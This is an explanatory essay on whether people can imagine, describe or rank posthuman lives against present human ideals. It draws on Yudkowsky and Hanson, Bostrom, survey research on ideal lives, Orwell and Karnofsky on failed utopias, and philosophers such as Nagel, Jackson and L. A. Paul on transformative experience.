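# Comparing posthuman futures with present human ideals: the limits of imagination and how to reason about unfamiliar preferences

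## What is being compared, and why anyone tries

People who ask how good the distant future could be have to compare lives they know with lives nobody has led. People now live for seventy or eighty years, and think and feel with human brains. In some possible futures, minds live many times longer and have thoughts and emotions that no one has today. Philosophers, psychologists and writers on technology disagree about whether anyone now alive can say what such a life would be like, and whether anyone can judge it better than a good life now. Anyone who hopes to influence the long-run future needs a view on both questions, because otherwise they cannot tell an improvement from a loss.

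The difficulty comes up quickly, as a short exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, and the economist Robin Hanson shows. They had been arguing on their shared blog about how suddenly AI might change the world. On 15 December 2008, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. He ruled out the usual excuses by stipulating that the power works with perfect precision and has no side effects, so its holder can't plead necessity. Doing nothing is also a choice, since it leaves the sick and the poor as they are.

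Hanson answered that he would think very carefully, work out whom to ask for advice, and listen to it. Yudkowsky called this "something of an evasion" and asked what Hanson would say if the economist Tyler Cowen had the power and Hanson were one of his advisers. Hanson said he would tell Cowen to make no sudden moves and to think before doing anything. He couldn't say what he would conclude, because if he could he wouldn't need to think. He also asked whether the thinking could wait until the problem turned up, since having an answer ready for an unlikely problem is "very expensive". One reader objected that about a hundred people die every minute, so 144,000 would die during a single day of reflection.

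### The terms

A utopia is an imagined ideal society, whether or not anyone would want to live in it. For example, the Reverend George Hawes preached about a heaven of diamond and gold with twelve gates, room for a hundred billion souls, and no locks, because everybody there is honest. A listener can accept that this is somebody's ideal without wanting to live there.

A eutopia is a future that is very good, however it looks to people now. The closest we have to an example is the present as seen from the past. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagines dropping Benjamin Franklin into the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. The present may not be a eutopia, but the example illustrates how someone could both approve of a future and be frightened by it.

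The standard definition of "posthuman" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). A posthuman is a being with at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could reach without new technology. Bostrom lists three such capacities: healthspan (staying fully healthy, active and productive), cognition, and emotion (enjoying life and responding fittingly to events and people). A woman of 170 with the body of a thirty-year-old would qualify even if her mind were ordinary. Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122, would not, because her vigour had declined a good deal by then. A being can meet the definition whether or not its life goes well, and Bostrom says outright that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

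A present ideal is what people now say, or show by their behaviour, that they would want in the best life or society. In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (2018), Hornsey and co-authors studied stated ideals. In two studies, with 2,392 and 6,239 participants, they asked people to choose their ideal level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, longevity and intelligence. The answers often did not cluster at the top of the scale, as they would if people simply wanted as much as possible of anything good. As The Swaddle reported in *Global study finds most people's ideal life is a happy medium*, participants on average wanted to live to 90, or to about 120 if a pill gave them eternal youth. Their average ideal IQ was about 130, which is high but well below genius level.

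People today don't share a single ideal either. Participants from what the researchers call holistic cultures, which stress contradiction, change and context, described more modest ideals. *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*, from the Association for Psychological Science, adds that answers from the Philippines and Indonesia, which are collectivist but not holistic, resembled those from other non-holistic countries, so collectivism probably doesn't explain the gap. The cultural difference appeared in ideals for the self but not in ideals for society. A later paper, *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, likewise reports that people do not universally want to maximise happiness (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

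People's behaviour can suggest otherwise. Bostrom cites an estimate that puts the value of a statistical life for prime-aged American workers at about $7 million. For example, if 10,000 workers each want an extra $700 to accept a risk that will kill one of them, together they are asking for $7 million for one death. He also cites a survey in which 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older, while 64% said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise, and no smoking, alcohol or stress. Bostrom suspects that the first question felt like a game and the second like a real choice. A more mundane explanation is that respondents had to answer the first question based on their own expectations of old age, and many people expect to be ill. The second question described a healthy regime, which may have made them imagine a healthier old age.

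That ambiguity is one reason for separating actual from idealised preferences. A diner who orders the mushroom soup has an actual preference for it. If the mushrooms are poisonous, her idealised preference, the one she would have with full information and careful reflection, is for something else. Bostrom, following the philosopher David Lewis, states a demanding version in which something is valuable for a person if and only if that person would value it when perfectly rational, perfectly well-informed and perfectly acquainted with it. The diner needs only information to Judge the soup, but judging a posthuman life also requires acquaintance with it, which nobody has. Bostrom therefore concedes that people's present enthusiasm for better memories and longer health can't prove that posthuman capacities are valuable.

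### Describing, imagining and ranking

The question "What would a very good future be like?" combines three tasks: describing a future, imagining it from the inside, and ranking it against another. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others, so a person might be able to describe a life of 1,000 healthy years but not imagine living it or rank it against a different life.

A life without ageing is fairly easy to describe. Someone is born in 1026, grows up, stops ageing at thirty and is still playing tennis in 2026. A fuller description would take more work, because it would have to settle what happens to marriage, careers and inheritance when nobody grows old, but it would still be a matter of stating facts.

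Imagining a posthuman life from the inside means having some sense of how it feels, at 800, to remember several hundred dead friends or to begin a ninth profession. Most people can't do this well. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* compares the human position to that of chimpanzees, which lack the mental capacity to understand what being human is like. The difficulty depends on which capacity has changed. Bostrom thinks he can partly imagine a longer lifespan, since he can easily conceive of projects that would keep him busy for many hundreds of years. He has much less to go on with new senses and emotions. His sketch of a 170th birthday mentions music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak, but a reader can understand this comparison without being able to imagine the music.

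People can still rank possible lives without knowing what living them would be like. Most people could probably say that 1,000 healthy years would be better than the same life ended by cancer at thirty, without knowing how it feels to be 800. The participants who took the hypothetical eternal-youth pill and stopped at 120 also ranked that lifespan above much longer ones without having experienced such long lives. Whether their ranking deserves much weight depends on what they had in mind when they gave it.

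The comparison can fail even when someone imagines a posthuman life well. A novelist might write a convincing day from someone's seven-hundredth year and still have no idea whether the whole life is better than ten hundred-year lives led by different people. There may be no answer, since Bostrom assumes only that some pairs of lives are comparable and leaves open whether all are.

Bostrom also offers a way to rank posthuman lives against human ones while describing them hardly at all. The range of lives open to posthumans is enormously larger than the range open to humans, so it would be odd if the smaller range already held all the best ones. He compares humanity to a tribe in a narrow valley that has never looked over the ridge. This argument is a decent reason to expect that some posthuman lives are better than any human life, but it doesn't help us find them, and such a large range presumably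 also includes horrors nobody has thought of.

### Leaving the question to a procedure

The day after his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky explained why he had pressed so hard. He had dodged the question himself for years. At first he assumed that any superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would inevitably do what was right. Later he designed schemes for a benevolent one that would decide what to do with the world. He expected any human attempt at an answer to fail, like an ape who supposes that human intelligence would mean more bananas. The argument that changed his mind goes roughly like this:

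1. Someone has no idea what a very good future would contain.
2. The same person trusts some procedure, such as building a superintelligence and asking it, to return a satisfactory answer.
3. To know that the procedure will do so, the person must know something about how it works and what would make its answer satisfactory.
4. Someone who knows that much could at least start to carry out the procedure unaided.
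5. There is an exception for questions that are clear but tedious, where a machine contributes only speed. The question of a good future is confusing, so the exception doesn't cover it.

Holding both 1 and 2 is therefore suspicious, and the person should try to answer the question. Yudkowsky leaves the third step implicit, but the argument needs it. His example is a program known to give a satisfactory answer to why anything exists at all. Anyone who could write that program should be able to try the same steps in their head. He still planned to leave the decision to a superintelligence rather than have people act on their own answers, and objected only to doing so while refusing to think about the question.

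He compared the refusal to designing an arithmetic chip by abstract reasoning without ever doing a sum. The comparison supports less than it seems to, because an engineer can trust a circuit without knowing its answers. Proving that the circuit handles one column of digits correctly and passes the carry to the next shows that it adds correctly, even for billions of sums that no person has ever done. But the proof relies on everyone agreeing what a correct sum is, and there is no comparable agreement about a good future. The practical advice still holds, since an engineer who works a few sums by hand may discover a mistake in the specification that the proof alone would never reveal.

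The third step of the argument is too strong as it stands, because an expert's track record can replace an understanding of the expert's method. A patient who can't read a scan can reasonably trust a radiologist to say whether a shadow is a tumour. But radiologists have a track record because biopsies later showed whether they were right, and nobody has a record of picking out eutopias. Anyone who wants to hand the question to a wiser adviser has to find evidence of reliability somewhere else, perhaps in how the adviser does on smaller questions where people can check the answers.

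The argument also misses procedures that people trust for their fairness. When one child cuts the cake and the other chooses, neither needs a theory of the correct slice. If a future is good partly because its inhabitants chose it in the right way, then some of the answer doesn't exist until they choose, and leaving that part blank doesn't evade the question. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that somebody still has to say what counts as the right way.

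So the argument shows that trust in a procedure needs backing, and trying the question oneself is a way to look for that backing that takes little effort. Yudkowsky used to believe that a mind should become as intelligent as possible as quickly as possible. Then he imagined having infinite computing power and saw that a mind could go on growing forever, so "more" couldn't be the purpose of life. He only then asked how fast a mind should grow for its owner's life to go well. He ran into the same problem with population, where a reason to want a quadrillion people seemed to be equally a reason to want a quintillion. Some account of what makes a single life worth living has to come first. This is only one person's report, and he is the author of the argument, but the mistake is real and he found it without answering the original question.

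### Whether the question is worth the time

Hanson didn't dispute that the question had an answer. He told Yudkowsky that somebody should be working on plans for unlimited power even if the chance of needing them was small. But he worried that people who overrate that chance will neglect other important futures, and he said much the same about global warming, which he considered real but given too much attention. In the comments on the second essay, he said that few people expect to meet a genie, and that people should work out their preferences in most detail for the situations they think most likely.

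Roughly, a scenario is worth thinking about now if *pG* + *B* > *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the scenario arises, *G* is what we would lose by waiting until then to start thinking about it, *B* is the value of what we learn about other situations, and *c* is what we give up to think about it now. Hanson argues that *p* is small, that *G* is also small if the thinking can wait, and that *c* is large.

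A commenter named Marcello argued for *B*. Suppose a man believes that the point of life is to travel west. If he learns that he would hate the land several hundred miles west, he has learned something about today's journey, and may find that whatever drew him west lies to the north. Another reader doubted that the long-run state of the universe should much affect how anyone lives now, except for people who devote their lives to planning it. That seems right, but those are the people this subject is for. A different commenter addressed *p* and *G*. Anyone deciding whether to favour a world of competing powers over one under a single power needs at least a rough idea, before either arrives, of how good each would be. Hanson allowed that a single dominant power was not very unlikely. That concession weakens his case for ignoring the question altogether, and leaves his objection mostly about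 how much effort it deserves.

Another commenter rejected the question itself. He said nobody can hold a person's identity constant while changing the circumstances that much. With unlimited power, he would see and understand so much more that his desires would bear no relation to anything he could predict now, and he was at least 95% confident that the same was true of every human being. If so, asking Hanson what he would do with the power amounts to asking what a different person would do.

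This may well be correct as a prediction, but Yudkowsky had already put the question in a way that avoids it. If Cowen holds the power and Hanson only advises, Hanson stays as he is, and he is reporting what he wants now.

The claim about identity is also hasty. Bostrom considers a prisoner with one day to live who is pardoned and can expect another forty years. His life expectancy has grown by a factor of 14,610, and he may be stunned, but he is still the same man. Bostrom thinks a person could survive much larger changes too, most clearly if they are gradual and freely chosen and leave memories and relationships in place. The person's desires may still change. In the early, still human stages of Bostrom's story, the person who used to watch four hours of television a day would rather play the saxophone in a jazz band, and has found new friends to replace the ones in the pub.

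## Why descriptions of ideal societies disappoint

Writers have been trying for several hundred years to describe a whole society that readers would want to live in, which is much harder than stating that somebody lives to 1,000. Readers who find the results boring or creepy sometimes conclude that an ideal society wouldn't be worth having. Whether they are right depends on why the descriptions fail.

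### Happiness as relief

George Orwell offered an explanation in *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, an essay in the December 1943 left-wing weekly *Tribune*. He signed it John Freeman, and Peter Davison, the editor of his complete works, later identified him as the author. Orwell writes that thousands of men will die in the Russian snows that Christmas Day, so he was writing during the war, although some accounts date the essay to 1948.

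George Orwell noticed that Charles Dickens could make happiness convincing when most utopian writers couldn't. The Cratchits, the poor family in *A Christmas Carol*, are in high spirits because for once they have enough to eat. Medieval songs about spring are similarly cheerful because spring brought milk, fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork in a smoky hut. Orwell concluded that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only by contrast with something worse. A writer who wants to show permanent happiness has to remove the hardship, and this also removes the relief. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache.

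One of Orwell's examples is Jonathan Swift. The last part of *Gulliver's Travels* describes the Houyhnhnms, intelligent horses without human failings, whom Swift admires. They never quarrel and nothing threatens them. They also feel no passion, choose their mates for good breeding, avoid too much affection, and seem rather glad to die. Orwell found them dreary, and thought that even the filthy, human-like Yahoos had more potential for development. Swift could attack human folly brilliantly, but he couldn't make a society without it interesting.

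The example doesn't quite support the explanation. Swift removed love along with the quarrels, and a life without love could be dreary whether or not it also lacked contrast.

Contrast can also recur within a good life. Somebody who gets hungry every evening can enjoy dinner every evening for eighty years without anyone having to starve. A society could stay good permanently while its members still got tired, missed their friends and lost at chess. Some pleasures don't depend on an earlier lack at all. Someone can enjoy a song heard through an open window without having missed it beforehand. So Orwell has a decent argument against unbroken bliss, but a future can be much better than the present without it.

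### Dull, homogeneous and alien

A lack of contrast might explain why utopias bore readers, but many utopias also frighten them. Holden Karnofsky's *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* says that detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien, and gives a cause for each.

A utopia sounds dull when the writer leaves out conflict. People get satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, they become friends by struggling together, and many jokes make fun of someone. If the inhabitants have no difficulties, the reader can't see what they would hope for or talk about.

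Descriptions of ideal societies sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of life in detail, and each appeals to a small part of the population. Readers then imagine everybody living that way and wonder who is forcing them to. For example, a village of keen gardeners sounds pleasant to a gardener, but other readers want to know what happens to people who hate gardening.

The third fault is that these societies sound alien. People value many things about their lives that they have never listed, and no writer can include them all in an invented world, so a reader who imagines living there feels that something is missing. Most people also prefer to change things one step at a time, so a world many steps away makes them uncomfortable even if they would have welcomed each step.

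Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day on average and can choose a new workplace every day. They earn points for their work, and unpleasant jobs earn them more leisure. Everyone has enough food and sleep, and spends the rest of the day on things like music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky grants that each of these would be an improvement for most people. But when he pictures them together, he sees fake smiles, and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it's all for. The picture gets worse when he adds that the community raises its children collectively, that saying thank you is taboo, and that counsellors help members follow a code of self-control.

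All three faults are easy to find here. Nobody seems to want anything they might fail to get, so the tennis has no stakes. One code applies to everybody, which makes a reader who dislikes it nervous about the counsellors. The taboo on thanks removes a habit so ordinary that few people would list it among the things they value.

Karnofsky was reacting to an encyclopaedia's summary of the novel, though, and almost any society sounds strange in that style. A summary of present-day Britain might say that adults spend about half their waking hours on weekdays doing tasks for an employer, send their children to state institutions from the age of five, and stop at coloured lights even when the road is empty. All of this is roughly true, and plenty of people there are happy. But some of the faults belong to Skinner's community itself, such as members being unable to thank each other, if the summary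 is right about that.

Aldous Huxley had used similar material sixteen years earlier in *Brave New World*, to describe a society he wanted readers to dislike. Its rulers have eliminated war and poverty, but also monogamy and strong emotion, and one character demands the right to be unhappy. Karnofsky suspects that this kind of satire is easy to write. A detailed utopia already makes readers uneasy, so Huxley only had to exaggerate the faults and have the inhabitants praise them.

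A more mundane explanation is that novels need conflict, so utopias make poor novels. This probably explains some of the disappointment, since nearly everything in the main anthology of utopian writing comes from fiction. The modern utopias Karnofsky considers most successful, *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, set most of their action where a happy civilisation meets a hostile one. But he doesn't think the need for conflict is the whole problem, because he finds plain summaries of utopias unappealing too.

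### Whole worlds and single improvements

Karnofsky also had several hundred people rate descriptions of utopias through Positly, an online survey service. He used the most appealing ones he could find and added some of his own. No full description averaged as much as 4 on a 5-point scale. Single properties scored much higher, as Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia*. "No one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict, and the absence of discrimination by race or gender each averaged at least 4.5.

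Much of this gap could arise because a description combines many features, each of which puts off some readers. Suppose a description has ten features, and each puts off one reader in ten, independently of the others. Only about 35% of readers (0.9 to the power of 10) will like all ten, although each feature has 90% support. Karnofsky's respondents gave ratings rather than yes-or-no votes, but the same effect will occur if readers mark down a whole world for its worst part.

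Each popular property is also the absence of a known evil, like the absence of toothache. A respondent who reads that no one goes hungry can imagine keeping the rest of her life, including her friends, her job and her religion. When she reads a full description of a society, she sees that she would have to give some of that up to live there.

The survey provides only limited evidence. The respondents were an online sample, overwhelmingly on the political left, and Karnofsky picked or wrote the texts himself. The averages also hide disagreement. A description that half of the respondents rated 5 and the other half rated 2 would average 3.5, even though half of them might be delighted to live there. The low scores are decent evidence that none of these descriptions pleases nearly everybody, but they don't show that nobody wants to live in any of them.

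The description that scored best has almost no detail about daily life. People may do whatever they like as long as they don't interfere with anyone else, technology has made everything affordable, and everyone is happy and has strong friendships. It resembles the framework in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, where people form voluntary communities and leave the ones they dislike. Karnofsky hadn't expected left-leaning respondents to prefer it, and a description that relied more on government scored very low.

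Karnofsky sees a dilemma in describing ideal societies. A writer who promises only freedom lets each reader fill in the life she wants, but the result is hard to picture and so not very compelling. Adding details makes the society easier to picture, but readers can then start to find it dull, homogeneous or alien. The winning description also had an unfair advantage, because it states that everyone feels fulfilled. *Walden Two* might have scored better if its description had ended with the same statement.

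### How much of a good thing people want

Some utopian writers may also be wrong about what people want. A writer who assumes that more of a good thing is always better will describe perfect harmony and constant joy, but *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (Hornsey et al.) gives good reason to doubt that assumption.

Their first study used an online panel in Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States. The second covered 27 countries and had 6,239 participants according to the abstract, though the figures for individual countries add up to 5,650, the number the Association for Psychological Science also gives. In the first study, people rated their ideal happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem from 0 to 100. They could write in any number for IQ and lifespan, or ask to live forever.

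| Ideal | Top of the scale | Answers in the first study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Happiness | "only happiness, no sadness ever" | fewer than 1 in 10 chose the top |
| Health | "completely healthy" | more than 1 in 3 chose the top |
| IQ | none | mean 122.5, after the researchers capped answers at 228 |
| Lifespan with normal ageing | "forever" | median 90 years |
| Lifespan with eternal youth | "forever" | median 120 years; 29.3% chose "forever" |

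Most ideals for the self clustered around 70 to 80 out of 100. Respondents also rated their ideal society on nine qualities, such as friendliness, morality, creativity and freedom from crime. The average ideal ranged from about 67 in Peru to 78 in the United States. The top of the friendliness scale was "absolute friendliness in all things", and respondents may have felt about that roughly as Karnofsky felt about the smiles in *Walden Two*. A writer who gives a society the maximum of every good quality is therefore likely to describe one that most people find excessive.

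Most of the questions couldn't have revealed a wish for a posthuman life, so the answers are weak evidence that people don't want one. For example, choosing 100 for happiness meant agreeing never to be sad again, even at a parent's funeral. The scale measures the mix of happiness and sadness, not how deeply people feel either, so a posthuman with far richer emotions than ours could also choose 75. People may also want things other than happiness. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* treats meaning, harmony and spirituality as parts of well-being that can matter as much as happiness to some people, or more.

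The IQ question has a different problem. Participants saw a diagram that labelled 130 as "above average intelligence" and went no higher than 160, which may have nudged them towards familiar scores. IQ also only ranks people against each other (a score of 130 is higher than about 98% of people's), so someone who wants everybody to think far better than anyone does today cannot express that as an IQ score. Health has a similar limit, since nobody could ask for more than complete health.

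Lifespan is the exception, because people could name any number. Even with youth guaranteed, at least half of them wanted 120 years or less, which is fairly strong evidence that many people's present ideal is far shorter than a posthuman lifespan. The other large group wanted no limit, so most people don't agree on 120. The figures for single countries are also unstable. With the pill, the median for Peru was 150 years in the first study and 500 in the second, while the median for China fell from about 200 to 120. Participants also weren't told whether anyone else would get the pill. A woman who expects to outlive her husband and children may choose 100 years for that reason, but want far more if they could take it too.

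### Too small or too empty

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries less that utopias will be unappealing than that they will be too modest. He thinks some concrete ones sound fairly pleasant, including, if one leaves out the suffering child on whom its happiness depends, the city of Omelas in a story by Ursula K. Le Guin.

Carlsmith distinguishes concrete visions of a good future, which give specific, human-scale detail, from sublime visions, which stress how far the future exceeds present understanding. One of his friends, for example, has a concrete vision of sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games all day. Literary utopias are usually more ambitious, but they tend to contain ordinary humans with different property laws or sexual customs. If people can one day greatly extend their lives and minds, such visions leave out most of what could change.

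Yudkowsky's ape, who expects human intelligence to mean more bananas, makes the same mistake. Bostrom similarly imagined in 2015 the great apes listing the pros and cons of evolving into humans. The apes would have been right about the bananas, which are now cheap and plentiful. But they couldn't have listed novels or mathematics, because they had no idea such things were possible.

The example works best as a warning about forecasts. The judgment that novels were worth having comes from humans, and an ape who understood the whole offer might still care only about the bananas. The apes' list could therefore be far too short as a forecast, even if the things it left out would not make life better for apes.

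A sublime vision avoids this mistake by dropping the list, but it can lose all its content. Carlsmith compares two accounts of heaven. In the first, angels sing hymns and people see their families again. In the second, heaven is eternal union with God in perfect love, which no finite mind can comprehend. The second account has no details like the hymns to object to, but it also gives people much less to look forward to. Orwell noticed that preachers who could terrify a congregation with hell used words like "bliss" to describe heaven, and hardly tried to say what the bliss consisted of. Carlsmith's remedy is to extend the best moments people have already had.

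Sublime visions lack detail for a different reason than the abstract freedom in Karnofsky's dilemma. Nozick leaves the details for people to fill in themselves, and people living now could begin to do so. In a sublime vision, the details are missing because nobody alive knows enough to supply them.

The literary critic Fredric Jameson thought such failures made utopias valuable. He argued that they reveal our inability to imagine a utopia, because writers can't imagine beyond the society that formed them. Orwell's account of heaven fits this well, since poor and overworked people imagined endless rest and streets of gold. If Jameson is right, a failed utopia is good evidence about its author's time but much weaker evidence about what could exist, because a society can exist without anyone having imagined it beforehand.

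### From a bad description to a bad future

Even if nobody can describe an ideal society in a way that most people find attractive, such a society could still be good, because Karnofsky and Carlsmith both think that a good society might not sound good when described. Karnofsky thinks that the present would have sounded horrible to most people in the past, and Yudkowsky makes a similar point with his example of Benjamin Franklin. In Karnofsky's view, utopias sound unattractive because they are hard to describe, and he sees no reason to think they are impossible. Carlsmith says that our failure to describe or imagine a perfect society is very little evidence about how good a society could be.

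If the faults that Karnofsky describes would have spoiled descriptions of ideal societies whether or not a very good future is possible, their failure is only weak evidence that it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 95% chance that every attempt so far would disappoint if a very good future is possible, and a 99% chance if it isn't. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then lower their estimate of the chance that a very good future is possible from 50% to about 49%.

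An unattractive description can count for much more against a particular proposal. A reader who objects to the taboo on thanks in *Walden Two* has a reason not to build that community, and a better description wouldn't remove it. If she objects that everyone there seems to play tennis, she has only found a gap in the summary, which Skinner could fill by saying what else people do and whether they can leave.

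Orwell didn't infer that a better society was impossible. He wrote that socialists should aim at human brotherhood rather than happiness, which might always be a by-product. He thought they could work to prevent another war without being able to describe a peaceful world in detail.

If descriptions of good futures would disappoint readers anyway, so would descriptions of bad ones, and advocates of a truly horrible future could also tell their critics to use more imagination. Anyone who thinks the future could be very good therefore needs separate grounds for thinking so. Karnofsky points to the world's past improvement through many small steps and experiments, and calls his confidence a "faith in the unseen". Carlsmith argues that the best experiences people have had already prove that life can be at least that good, and that human brains are far from the physical limits on what a mind could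 be.

Carlsmith also acknowledges that he might be wrong, because humans may not be able to value anything much deeper or more intense than what they have now. In that case, far greater minds could exist and live lives as rich as he hopes, but those lives wouldn't be much better by any standard humans hold.

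## Judging a life one has never lived

Karnofsky and Carlsmith think that a very good future could sound unappealing because such futures are hard to describe. Even a perfect description might not be enough, because people can't learn some things from descriptions. Someone who has never been in love can read a hundred novels about it and still be surprised when it happens. If posthumans have emotions that nobody has felt yet, everyone alive today is in that position, and has no accounts of those emotions to read.

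### What a description leaves out

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). Bats find their way by sonar, which works differently from every human sense, so people have no reason to think it feels like anything they have experienced. Nagel argued that experience limits what people can imagine because it supplies the material for imagination. A man who pictures himself with webbed arms, catching insects at dusk, is only imagining what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat.

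The philosopher Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) describes a case closer to a posthuman with a new sense, in which a man called Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups. If researchers blindfold Fred, shuffle the tomatoes and let him look again, he sorts them the same way. He explains that the groups are two different colours, as different as yellow and blue, although everybody else sees only red. The researchers might find that his eyes separate wavelengths that other people's eyes don't. That would be excellent evidence that he sees an extra colour, but they still wouldn't know what it looks like. Jackson adds that if surgeons could give everybody eyes like Fred's, people would be excited to find out at last, which would be strange if they already knew.

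Jackson's more famous example is Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is false. He later changed his mind, as the title of *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* in The Philosophers' Magazine indicates.

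People can reject Jackson's conclusion and still think Mary gains something. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that she gains the ability to imagine and remember red, but no new fact. Jackson answers in *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986) that she gains both, though he admits he can't prove it. The disagreement matters a great deal for theories of the mind but not much here. If Mary had to decide in advance whether colour vision was worth an operation, she would be missing the same thing whether we call it a fact or an ability.

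Jackson also points out that someone who received Fred's eyes would know more about his experience but still wouldn't know what it is like to be Fred. Similarly, a woman who felt a posthuman emotion for an hour would learn something, but little about a life in which it had shaped a person's marriage and work for three centuries.

Jackson mentions David Hume's example of a person who has seen some shades of blue and can work out what a missing shade looks like. This helps explain why Bostrom finds a longer life easier to imagine than a new emotion. Ten extra years of good health are probably like the missing shade of blue, whereas a new emotion might be more like red for Mary.

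### Paul's argument

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that such gaps in knowledge cause trouble for rational choice. In her opening chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, she imagines a person who has a single chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and permanent. All the person's friends have already done it, and they say that they love it and that modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens. But they can't explain what it's like to a mere human. Paul's argument goes roughly like this:

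1. To choose rationally, a person assigns a value to each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest expected value.
2. When people make a big choice about their own lives, the value they want to go by depends on what each life would be like to live.
3. Nobody can know what it is like to be a vampire before becoming one.
4. So a person can't assign a value to life as a vampire, and can't choose rationally on that basis.

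The expected value of an option is the sum of *p* × *u* over its possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of an outcome and *u* is its value to the person choosing. In a talk called *The Transformative Experience*, Paul says the value of an unknown experience is, in a certain sense, "not defined". If *u* is undefined for even one outcome, the whole sum is undefined.

She also gives a less dramatic example. A diner in Thailand has to choose between ripe pineapple, which she likes, and durian, which she has never tasted. Some people find durian repulsive and others call it the king of fruits. The diner can't choose the taste she prefers, because she doesn't have a preference yet.

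Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes who they are. Villiger, in a survey of the replies to Paul, describes the second kind as a radical change in a person's point of view. Tasting durian for the first time is only epistemically transformative, so the diner can toss a coin to decide whether to try it. A transformative experience in the full sense is both. Paul's real-life examples are having a first child and getting a cochlear implant, in the case of a man who has been deaf from birth and has built his life around the Deaf community.

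In a posthuman version of Paul's vampire story, a surgeon might offer to add one emotion to a woman's life. It comes on in the company of old friends, lasts about ten minutes, and resembles neither joy nor affection. The woman can't imagine both lives and compare them, and the emotion may change what she wants from her friends. She also has less to go on than the person in Paul's story, who can talk to vampires, because nobody has ever felt this emotion.

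Paul argues that nobody can rationally choose to become a vampire by weighing up what each life would be like. She accepts that someone could choose rationally by ignoring their own expectations and going by how people in general respond to being bitten. But she finds this unsatisfying, because the person's own future is at stake and they naturally care what it would be like for them. This objection has less force for someone asking whether a world of posthumans would be better than a world of humans. They won't live in either, so they should want general facts about how such lives go, but nobody has collected any.

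The premise about value also needs qualification, because parts of a life can matter for reasons other than how they feel. A deaf man might want an implant so that he can hear a smoke alarm, and he can judge that benefit beforehand. If most of the value of posthuman life came from benefits like staying alive, Paul's argument would apply only to the remaining value.

### Choosing anyway

The obvious way to learn about an unfamiliar life is to ask somebody who lives it. Paul thinks such testimony is useful but incomplete, and she is suspicious of the vampires because they now have vampires' preferences. The bite might make everybody enthusiastic about having been bitten, whether or not it improved their lives. A careful listener could allow for this by asking about specifics, such as whether the vampires still see their human friends. Whether the human's preferences or the vampire's should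 count is a further problem.

None of this helps the first person to be bitten, or the woman with the surgeon. If a few volunteers go before her, she will have some testimony, but most of them will have expected to like the result.

Paul's answer is that people should choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become. As Bykvist (2015) puts it in a review of *Transformative Experience*, the discovery must have value whether the experience itself is good or bad. People can choose this way even when nobody has lived the life in question, and the approach arguably works best then, because there is most to discover.

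But discovery has the same value whether the experience is good or bad, so it can't help anyone choose between two unfamiliar lives. If the surgeon offers the woman a choice of two new emotions, she will discover something either way. One volunteer could find out roughly what an emotion is like, and humanity would learn little more by giving it to ten billion people at once. The wish to discover is therefore a decent reason to run an experiment, but not to choose a whole future.

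Another reply, which the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended, is to treat the value as unknown instead of undefined and spread probability over the possibilities, which the diner can do without knowing what durian tastes like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pineapple is worth 6 to her, while durian is worth 20 if she loves it and −10 if she hates it. If she thinks these are equally likely, durian has an expected value of 5, so she should order the pineapple. If she learns that 60% of people with similar tastes love durian, its expected value rises to 8, so she should order the durian.

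This answer works well for durian, because she can ask other tourists about it and knows from other foods how much loving or hating a breakfast matters to her. For a life that nobody has led, there is no one to ask, and the best and worst outcomes may lie far outside anything she has experienced. Suppose that an ordinary good life is worth 100, and someone gives a posthuman life a 50% chance of being worth 80, a 49% chance of being worth 120, and a 1% chance of being worth 10,000. Its expected value is about 199, almost twice that of the ordinary life. If the last figure is −10,000 instead, the expected value is about −1. The method still gives an answer, but that answer depends almost entirely on a guess about the most extreme 1%.

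People can also know how a good is structured without knowing how it feels. Jackson allows that Mary could learn from black-and-white lectures that yellow is nearly as different from blue as white is from black. The woman might similarly learn that the new emotion will make her more attentive to her friends and won't fade with repetition. She could then reasonably expect it to be better than an emotion with the opposite properties.

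This reply holds up better than the others when no one has lived the life in question, since a designer could specify the structure in advance. How much it helps depends on how much of the good is structural. An outsider can check a large part of friendship, such as whether people visit a friend in hospital. Music is harder to judge from outside, because someone deaf from birth could know every note of a symphony and still not know why the audience is crying.

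Jackson mentions H. G. Wells's story *The Country of the Blind*, in which a sighted man can't convince a blind community that he has an extra sense. They notice that he avoids ditches and wins fights, and think he has these abilities and nothing more. They are wrong, but they still know enough to see that his condition has advantages.

### Forecasting one's own feelings

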